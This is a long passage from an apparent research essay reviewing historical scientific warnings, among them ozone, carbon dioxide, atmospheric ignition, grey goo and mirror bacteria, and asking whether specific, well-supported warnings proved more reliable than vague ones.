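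In 2025 glaciologists still had no firm date for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Most expected the Amundsen Sea glaciers to keep retreating through this century even if emissions fell sharply. In some simulations, the present ocean temperature, if it lasts, is enough to destroy much of the sheet eventually. A review that year, led by Chris Stokes of Durham University, concluded that even 1.5°C of warming is probably too much for the polar ice sheets and could raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries. But estimates of how long the collapse will take run from a couple of centuries to more than a thousand years, much the same range as in 1982. The verdict is "vindicated" for the Peninsula's ice shelves and "open" for the collapse of the whole sheet.

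### The quarrel over the 1983 report

Congress passed Carter's fuel programme in 1980 and, in the same law, asked the National Academy for a comprehensive study of carbon dioxide, including its economic and social effects. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed Scripps and had worked on the JASON study, chaired the committee. Its nearly 500-page report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. In it, the committee expressed deep concern and recommended more research but not an immediate move away from fossil fuels.

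In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that scientists had been moving towards a consensus for action, and that Nierenberg had undermined it. They said his summary played down the worries of the committee's physical scientists and relied on its economists, who thought people would adapt. If the historians are right, the science was specific enough in 1983, but one influential person kept governments from hearing it.

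Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, replied with a close reading of the committee's papers. They are William Nierenberg's son, son-in-law and daughter, so they had a reason to defend him, but the documents they cite are hard to dismiss. Congress had asked the committee to cover economics. A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote most of the summary. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the report's balance was about right, and those two objected from opposite sides. The committee's executive secretary told Oreskes that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection.

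One disputed sentence said that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was more likely to be in the lower part of Charney's range. Oreskes and her colleagues thought Nierenberg had inserted it without evidence. Nierenberg and colleagues trace it to a panel that had compared the warming so far with the increase in carbon dioxide. If the preindustrial level was about 300 parts per million, the increase had been small and the sensitivity might be as high as 4.5°C. A much lower starting level would mean that a larger increase had produced the same warming, so the sensitivity had to be below about 3°C. Another chapter put the preindustrial level at perhaps 265 parts per million, which gave the sentence a basis. But the panel had said its reasoning held only if nothing else had affected the temperature, and aerosols were hiding part of the warming.

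The reply is more convincing on the main question, since Nierenberg does not seem to have overruled anybody. JASON had already written in 1979 that it was not the time for "far-reaching actions", Charney's group had recommended no policy, and another Academy panel had said in 1980 that people could learn faster than the problem would develop. A committee can still agree unanimously on a complacent tone, and one reviewer, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the draft gave the impression of "let's cool it".

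### Would more detail have brought earlier action?

*Changing Climate* was much more specific than anything before it, and most of the added detail made the problem look less urgent. Nordhaus replaced the usual assumption, that fuel use would grow by 4.3% a year indefinitely, with a model of energy demand. This moved the expected doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide from about 2035 to about 2070. Revelle lowered the forecast for sea-level rise, and the agriculture chapter expected little harm to American farms. Several of these estimates were reasonable, and Nordhaus's is still close to later projections, but each of them gave officials a reason to wait.

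Two days before *Changing Climate* appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency published a study with a far more alarming forecast: 2°C of warming by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100, and a rise in sea level of between 48 and 380 cm. The study found only one policy that would make much difference, a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000. Even that would have reduced the warming only from 5°C to 3.5°C, and the study concluded that a ban was politically and economically impossible. It therefore recommended more research and preparations for a warmer world. The two reports gave nearly the same advice despite their very different forecasts, because neither team knew of an affordable substitute for fossil fuels.

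The contrast with CFCs supports this explanation. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that governments acted faster on ozone than on climate, even though the science of ozone depletion developed later. Five companies in four countries dominated the production of CFCs, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, transport, farming and heating in every country. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a recognisable solution, and climate a "wicked" one, which people can only manage. These labels may be too neat, since ozone looked much less tame while DuPont was still fighting regulation. But cutting carbon dioxide emissions does cost more than replacing CFCs, however well people understand the mechanism.

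Governments did not wait for a more exact number either. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science, still gave the likely range for a doubling as 1.5°C to 4.5°C, the same range Charney's group had given 34 years earlier. By then countries had signed a climate treaty in 1992 and agreed in 1997 on binding cuts for the richer ones. The main change since Charney's report had been in the weather. In 1983 the Academy's committee looked for warming beyond natural variation and decided it could not yet see any. In June 1988, during a severe heatwave and drought, Hansen told the Senate he was 99% certain that the warming trend was not natural variation.

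Scientists already knew from the mechanism that it was risky to wait until the warming could be seen. Verner Suomi, who wrote the introduction to Charney's report, warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late, because the oceans delay the warming and more is on its way by the time anyone notices it. Global emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since 1983.

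More detail about the remedy might have helped more than a more precise estimate of the warming. At a meeting in March 1982, the Academy's committee agreed that talk of reducing emissions was premature and that it should not work out what reductions would cost. In a passage that few people noticed, it suggested that it might be easier to start with the other greenhouse gases. Governments did start with one group of them, CFCs, under the Montreal Protocol, but they did so to protect the ozone layer.

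## Three detailed warnings without observed harm: atmospheric ignition, self-replicating machines and mirror bacteria

People remember the warnings about CFCs and carbon dioxide partly because they came true, so anyone who studied only those two might overestimate how often a warning with a clear mechanism is right. Physicists in 1942, an engineer in 1986 and a group of biologists in 2024 each described how a new technology might destroy much or all of life on Earth, and nobody has observed any of the harm. The physicists calculated that their scenario could not happen. The engineer later concluded that nobody needed to build the machine he had feared, and the biologists asked everyone not to build the organism.

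### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to make an atomic bomb, which gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the bomb's heat might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. That energy might heat the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned.

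*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated the chance of atmospheric ignition as very low. Robert Oppenheimer still thought the matter serious enough to take a train from Berkeley to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. They agreed that the question needed experiments. But when the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

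Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast heated air gains and loses energy, because a fusion fire can spread only if the gain is faster in each newly heated region.

The energy gain comes from fusion between nitrogen nuclei. The nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires extreme heat. The most favourable reaction turns two of them into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The energy loss occurs because the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region and cannot help sustain the reaction.

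The three physicists had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV as useful heat. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. A real bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. They also calculated that a fire could not sustain itself in a ball of air less than about 57 metres in radius. By a rough estimate, heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, whereas the 1945 test bomb fissioned less than two kilograms of metal.

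Atmospheric ignition was unusually easy to rule out by calculation because every version of the fear required fusion to produce energy faster than it was lost. The physicists therefore needed only an upper limit on the fusion rate, not the true rate. Harold Johnston could not rely on such a limit when he studied the effect of aircraft exhaust on ozone, because one revised reaction rate could reverse the answer.

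The 1946 report ended less confidently than it began, allowing that the air might burn in some less simple way. It called for further work because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the missing measurements. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly what the measurements were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the air did not ignite.

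In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, studied what it would take for a self-sustaining fusion reaction to spread on Earth. They found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and that starting the reaction would then take a 20-million-megaton bomb. The warning is rated "unfounded".

### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction that wasn't

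Good physicists can still badly misjudge a bomb's yield. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a fusion device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the device's designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

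The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. They treated the lithium-7 in the fuel as inert and expected only the lithium-6 to contribute, but the lithium-7 supplied much of the energy. Nielsen (2026) gives this explanation in *Which Future?* and is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and were right that nitrogen in the atmosphere would not ignite.

This explanation appears to be false, though it would parallel the ozone models that left out reactions on clouds. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) explains that physicists did greatly underestimate one lithium-7 reaction before the test. Their estimate of its rate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when scientists at Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore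 independently got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be known.

The surprising yield was not the main reason the islanders were exposed, either. *CASTLE BRAVO* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history that relies heavily on the test team's own records, reports that the designers had also calculated an upper limit on the yield for safety purposes, and that Bravo's 15 megatons lay within it. This limit did not keep fallout off the islands, where about 665 people received too much radiation. Fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, and a 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's.

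The 1946 safety factor was only 1.6 at its lowest, so an error as large as Bravo's, a factor of about two, would have eliminated it. But it was that low only at temperatures no bomb could reach, and wherever the physicists were uncertain, they had already assumed what made ignition more likely. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the bomb's yield, which is much harder than showing that a quantity stays within a safe limit.

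### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a cautious calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

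Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Reducing the calculated risk further would hardly change the total, which can never be lower than the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

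One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted.

Their main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%. The argument did contain an error, because the physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the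 Earth had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two other researchers spotted this. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that a physicist described the risk of disaster from the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, as below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be nearly that sure that such an estimate contains no mistake.

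One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. A plausible mechanism is therefore a reason to take the remaining doubt seriously, even after somebody has calculated that it won't work. It is hard, though, to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. They acknowledge that for most of these cases we have very little idea what that chance is, and the estimate of the overall risk depends heavily on it.

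The best way to reduce the doubt is to find separate arguments that would not all fail together. The 1946 calculation, the measurements at Oak Ridge and decades of nuclear tests now provide such arguments against atmospheric ignition, whereas in 1945 there was only the theory. Ord and colleagues also use Bravo as an example of a flawed model and give the lithium-7 explanation accepted in 2008. They seem to have been wrong about the cause, but their argument depends only on the prediction having been wrong, and it was off by a factor of about two.

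### Grey goo

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines the size of large molecules, which he called assemblers. They would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place for a chemical bond to form, and could build almost anything bond by bond.

A single assembler would work too slowly to be useful. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that one making a billion bonds a second would take 19 million years to produce an ounce of material. Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become 68 billion in ten hours. Given enough material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

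Drexler warned of tough, omnivorous machines that would outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario known as "gray goo".

The doubling times make the warning look more rigorous than it was. They describe how fast the machines would multiply if somebody could build them and they could find everything they needed in the wild. To escape a laboratory and destroy all life, an assembler would also have to digest wood, soil and flesh, extract energy from them, copy itself accurately and survive predators. Drexler argued that this was possible, partly because bacteria already do most of these things, but nobody had shown that a machine could. The warning was at Level 2, although it gave an exact figure for one of its steps.

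Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, so the harm from one accident or attack could keep growing. Joy thought the only realistic remedy was to give up some lines of research altogether. The article made the warning more urgent but added very little about how the harm would happen.

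That same month Robert Freitas, who studied medical uses of nanotechnology, examined one of the missing steps. Machines that turned plants and animals into copies of themselves would give off heat. Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the world by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. The physicists in 1946 had also used energy to set a limit, but theirs ruled the harm out, whereas Freitas's only gave people more time to respond.

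### Impossible, or merely unnecessary?

Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To control a reaction, a machine would have to control all the atoms around the place where the bond forms. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them. An atom that bonded to a finger also might not come off. Smalley called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

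Drexler replied that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules and let them react by ordinary chemistry, and that his proposal had never involved fingers gripping single atoms. Ribosomes already do something similar in cells, where they build proteins by joining amino acids in a programmed order. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler wanted to use dry machinery quite unlike either. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of frightening children.

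Drexler and Smalley each had a point. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things to order, so Smalley's objection cannot rule out every such machine, but ribosomes do not show that a dry, rigid assembler would work. Experiments have supported Drexler on a very small scale. In 1999 two researchers at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to bond a single molecule of carbon monoxide to a single iron atom on a cold metal surface. A general-purpose assembler would have to make billions of different bonds without a mistake. In 2006 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler or proved that one is impossible.

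Drexler raised a different objection in 2004. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that no manufacturer would need machines that could live in the wild. Productive capacity could still double repeatedly if a desktop-sized factory made the parts for a second one. The machinery inside would be fixed in place and would depend on purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. A free-living assembler would have to carry its own power supply, chemical plant and instructions, which would make it harder to design and worse at manufacturing.

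This objection doesn't depend on whether Smalley was right. If assemblers are impossible, there is no danger from them and no benefit either. If they are possible, Phoenix and Drexler's argument is a reason to think an accident much less likely, because nobody would build a self-sufficient replicator by mistake while trying to build something useful. But the argument is about incentives, so it doesn't apply to somebody who wants to do harm. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that a determined group might one day build such a machine and called for a ban on anything resembling one. They were more worried that nanotechnology would make new weapons cheap.

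The verdict on grey goo is "open", although the accidental version has lost most of its support. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and recommended giving more attention to the tiny particles that industry was already making, some of which might be toxic. That year Drexler told *Nature* that coining the term "grey goo" had been a mistake. It had drawn attention away from likelier scenarios and towards the most vivid one.

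### Life in mirror image

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed.

No such organism exists. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. Scientists cannot make one yet and probably won't be able to for at least a decade. A few had hoped to eventually, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules last longer in the body and might make good drugs.

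In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria, because they might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many of the world's ecosystems. The group included some of the researchers who had wanted to make the bacteria, as well as the geneticist George Church and Thomas Inglesby, one of Fouchier's critics.

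Living things recognise each other largely by shape. An immune system that evolved to fight ordinary bacteria may do poorly against mirror-image ones, much as a right-handed glove does not fit a left hand. The viruses and other predators that limit bacteria outdoors may also do poorly against them. Adamala and colleagues have evidence for parts of this path and have to infer the rest.

| Step | What rests on evidence | What is inference |
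|---|---|---|
| The bacterium escapes | Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories | Somebody will one day be able to make it |
| It finds food | Some nutrients have no handedness, and they are common in nature | It could live on these well enough to compete |
| It enters a body | Ordinary bacteria often get through skin, gut and lungs | Mirror bacteria would too |
| The immune system fails to stop it | Mirror proteins resist the cutting that helps immune cells recognise them, and do not reliably trigger antibodies | A whole, living mirror bacterium would also escape |
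| Predators fail to stop it | Viruses that attack bacteria depend on molecules of the usual handedness | Most other predators would also fail |
| It spreads worldwide | Invasive species with few predators can spread fast | A mirror bacterium would behave like one |

The warning is therefore at Level 2, but several of its links have more support than those in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had. Adamala and colleagues accordingly say only that they cannot rule out the worst outcome and that their analysis is necessarily uncertain.

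The best arguments against the fears of 1974 do not help much with mirror bacteria. Bernard Davis argued that the feared combinations had already arisen in nature. Mirror bacteria never have, so we cannot infer from their absence how they would fare. The specialists at Falmouth argued that a bacterium needs many abilities to cause disease. Adamala and colleagues suspect that a mirror bacterium might need hardly any of them, since those abilities serve largely to get past defences that may not work on it.

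The most serious scientific objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, because they could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria, their competitors, live on. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but think freedom from predators might outweigh it. As with aircraft exhaust and ozone, the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The immune response is also uncertain, because the experiments used single molecules, and a weakened response might still clear an infection.

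Other critics accept that there may be a risk but think it far too early to restrict research. The group's proposals would stop work that aims to create mirror organisms, and the production of certain key components, but would not restrict mirror drugs or most research on synthetic cells. Chemists who make mirror molecules reasonably want to know exactly what would be restricted. Two members of the group, writing for Think Global Health in 2025, admitted that it was not yet clear what the rules on components should be or how anyone would enforce them.

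The case for restraint is strong mainly because little would be lost. Drug companies can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, just as Phoenix and Drexler's factory could work without free-living assemblers. The safeguards also look weak. Scientists could design the bacteria to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but Adamala and colleagues expect that someone could remove this dependence fairly easily. They also doubt that anyone could deploy drugs or resistant crops widely enough to stop an organism that had already spread through the wild.

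Researchers have responded quickly. By mid-2025, as far as the group knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris followed in June, with more planned in Manchester and Singapore. The National Academies began an independent study, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. The restraint is largely voluntary, so the group wants governments and funders to turn it into lasting policy.

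Unlike the moratorium of 1974, this one could last indefinitely. Rowe and Martin tested the earlier fear by making the organism in question, but nobody could safely do that with mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. If immune cells handled these molecules well, one of the most important links in the warning would weaken. The verdict is "open" for now, and may remain so if nobody ever builds the organism.

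Publishing a detailed warning about something people might build can itself be risky. Nielsen, who cut a passage on dangerous viruses from the published version of a talk, observes that critics can call a warning too vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. The mirror-life group published a 300-page technical report, which was probably less risky than it would have been if the technology had been close to ready. The detail gave immunologists and ecologists specific claims to dispute.

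Most members of the mirror bacteria group began as sceptics and became deeply concerned as they worked through the path to harm step by step. In 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had examined just as carefully how a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and found that it would not. Both mechanisms were specific enough to check, but nobody could have predicted the result from the amount of detail.

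## What separated the sound warnings from the unsound ones

Here are the ten main warnings from the historical cases, listed by date, each with the level it had reached when first made.

| Warning | Level | Vaguest part | Evidence that came later | What people did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | 2 | How readily nitrogen fuses | Calculation by 1946, measurements in the 1950s | Judged the risk very low and tested the bomb | Unfounded |
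| Ice age from aerosols, 1971 | 2 | Whether the air would get that dusty | Better calculations within a few years | Cut sulphur for other reasons | Unfounded |
| Supersonic aircraft, 1971 | Nearly 3 | Amount of exhaust, competing reactions | Forecasts that changed direction twice in ten years | Started a research programme | Open |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 2 | Survival in the gut, route into human cells | Mouse experiments within five years | Paused for seven months, then set rules and relaxed them | Unfounded for ordinary cloning |
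| CFCs, 1974 | Nearly 3 | Size of the loss, reactions on surfaces | Balloon samples after a year, the ozone hole after eleven | Banned most sprays, then signed a treaty | Part vindicated, part right harm by the wrong path, part averted |
| West Antarctic ice, 1978 | 2 | Timing | Ice shelves broke up from 1995 | Nothing specific | Vindicated for the shelves, open for the sheet |
| Carbon dioxide, 1979 | 3 for warming, 2 for harm | Who would suffer, and how | Clear warming within about ten years | Signed a treaty, made limited cuts | Vindicated for warming |
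| Grey goo, 1986 | 2 | How a machine could live in the wild | Nothing decisive | Very little | Open |
| Altered flu viruses, 2011 | About 3 | Probability of an escape | Accident records, too few to settle it | Paused funding, later banned it | Open |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 2 | Whether they could compete for food | None yet | Stopped voluntarily | Open |

Three of the ten came true at least in part, three were unfounded and four are open.

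### Were the more specific warnings more often true?

Four warnings started at or near Level 3, where each link in the causal path has independent support. Two of these, about CFCs and carbon dioxide, have been settled, and both came true. Six warnings started at Level 2, where at least one link is a guess. Four of these have been settled, and only the one about Antarctic ice came true, in part.

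We would expect this if specific warnings were more reliable, but six settled cases are very few. If a warning's level of specificity had nothing to do with the outcome, two warnings picked at random from the six would both be true one time in five.

The pattern also depends on the date assigned to the carbon dioxide warning. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first credible warning to the 1890s, when Arrhenius did his calculation. Nobody knew then whether the gas was building up in the air, so the path was at Level 2. With that date, the pattern almost disappears, because the score is one out of one near Level 3 and two out of five at Level 2.

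The sample provides even less evidence about the vaguest warnings, because its only warnings at Level 0 or Level 1 are some early statements about recombinant DNA.

### Support matters more than detail

Detail alone was a poor guide to whether a warning was sound. Rasool and Schneider calculated the cooling from aerosols to a tenth of a degree, and Drexler gave his assemblers a copying time of 1,000 seconds, but neither figure supported the weak steps in the predicted path to harm. The sounder climate forecasts of the time were no more precise, but other groups' results agreed with them. Molina and Rowland likewise relied on measurements that several laboratories had made for other purposes, so a single mistake was unlikely to have affected them all.

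The cases therefore suggest that support matters more than detail, but support for every link shows only that a harm can happen by that route. Another effect may offset the harm, as chemists found with aircraft exhaust, or a different route may cause more harm, as over Antarctica. The comparison also risks being circular, because true claims tend to gain support over time. A fair test should count only the support a warning had at the start, which is hard to reconstruct once the outcome is known.

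### Is it worse to be vague about the size or the source?

Uncertainty about how much ozone would be lost did surprisingly little to weaken the case against CFCs. Official forecasts of the eventual loss ranged from 2% to 16.5%, but the gases responsible were the same in every forecast. By contrast, the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA could not say which genes or bacteria were dangerous, so the rules restricted whole classes of harmless work.

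Both sides of the dispute about altered flu viruses agreed on the source of the danger, but their estimates of its probability were too far apart to settle whether to allow the work. Timing mattered for the West Antarctic ice, because people could adapt to a slow collapse much more easily than to a fast one.

A government therefore doesn't need to know how large a harm will be if the remedy is cheap, or if it would choose the same remedy for a small harm and a large one. It needs that estimate if the remedy might cost as much as the harm. Vagueness can make a warning less useful, but it doesn't make the warning less likely to be true, and may make it more likely, because a broad claim can come true in more ways.

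### Does it help to name the test?

Molina and Rowland predicted how the amount of CFC-11 would fall with height, and balloon measurements could have proved them wrong within a year. Mercer named the ice shelves he expected to break up first. Berg's committee asked for experiments on recombinant DNA, and the results counted against its warning.

Passing a test is evidence that a warning is true, but naming one is not. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of being true, and predicts an observation that would turn up 90% of the time if the warning is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the observation turns up, the chance that the warning is true rises to 66%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 5%. Until the result is in, the people who issued the warning deserve credit for honesty, but the chance that it is true stays at 30%.

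A practicable test helps people find out sooner whether a warning is sound. Calculation or experiment settled the fears about atmospheric ignition and recombinant DNA within about five years. The warnings about grey goo and altered flu viruses are still unresolved, and nobody has proposed a decisive test for either. This is not necessarily the fault of the people who gave the warnings, since testing some dangers directly means risking the harm. Opponents of a warning can also be asked what evidence would change their minds. DuPont promised to act on "credible evidence" about CFCs without saying what evidence would qualify.

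### Which warnings people remember

All ten warnings are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember warnings that came true or were spectacular, and forget most of the dull ones that came to nothing, as well as dull ones about problems that somebody quietly fixed. Specific warnings have a better record relative to vague ones than the ten cases suggest if dozens of vague warnings came to nothing in the 1970s and nobody recorded them, but a worse one if the forgotten failures were specific.

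Precautions also make it harder to tell whether the predicted harm would have happened without them. This especially affects well-supported warnings, because people are more likely to act on them. Anyone who grades these warnings also knows how most of them turned out, and will find gaps more easily in the ones that failed. Ideally, people would grade the original documents without knowing the outcome, but it would be hard to find competent judges who did not already know about cases such as the ozone hole.

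### Fourteen hazards and 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a larger collection, though it has biases of its own. The first volume, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs. It dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. A second volume, published in 2013, added 20 case studies, according to The Nature Institute. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list the questions each study had to answer, including when the first plausible warning came, where the knowledge came from and what societies did with it.

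Every case study in the 2001 volume is about a correct warning that people failed to act on. The editors even left out climate change because, as Grassl and Metz recall, the legitimate controversy about it still seemed too great. The collection can therefore show how slowly people respond to sound warnings, but it can't be used to estimate what share of warnings are sound.

The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that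 the risk was not there.

| How they classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

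Ozone depletion and global warming were both on the list of alleged false alarms but ended up among the real risks. The four genuine false alarms, all in the United States, concerned saccharin, irradiated food, a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu.

Two of the unsound warnings show how a scientifically credible mechanism can mislead. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, but through a process that most scientists now think is irrelevant to people. Only the step from rats to humans lacked support. In 1976 a new flu virus infected a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and scientists had theories that major epidemics came every eleven years and that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy. The timing fitted both theories, but no epidemic followed.

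Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because their definition leaves out every false warning that regulators ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but it is in the group of eleven because no government restricted the vaccine. If all eleven of those alarms were false, the settled cases would include 15 false warnings and 28 true ones, so about a third would be false. The 88 cases are also not a random sample, since they came from lists that sceptics and others had already drawn up.

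*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) made a more damaging criticism of the journal article behind the chapter, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that the article called some risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. In some cases it treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact, and in others a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. The objection has some force, since the risks classed as real include the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate alongside asbestos in schools. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms would still be few.

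Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he took 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that another researcher had published in 1977. That researcher chose them because they were controversial, before later research had settled many of them. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. His verdicts are still open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite him for the claim that mercury in fish was a false alarm, but they class it as a real risk.

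Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They also appeared more often when the news was not already full of other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. These clues are only rough, since Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, was not working as a research scientist. They don't help much with the ten historical cases, because nearly all of those warnings came from scientists at well-known institutions. Neither Mazur nor Hansen and Tickner graded how much of the mechanism a warning gave, so the wider samples don't test the value of specificity.

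### When a precaution is worth its cost

Acting on a false alarm need not be a serious mistake. The American rule on saccharin required a label. A simple rule shows how the cost of acting affects how much evidence we need:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss the precaution would prevent if the danger is real, and C is the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost when p is greater than C/L, the break-even probability.

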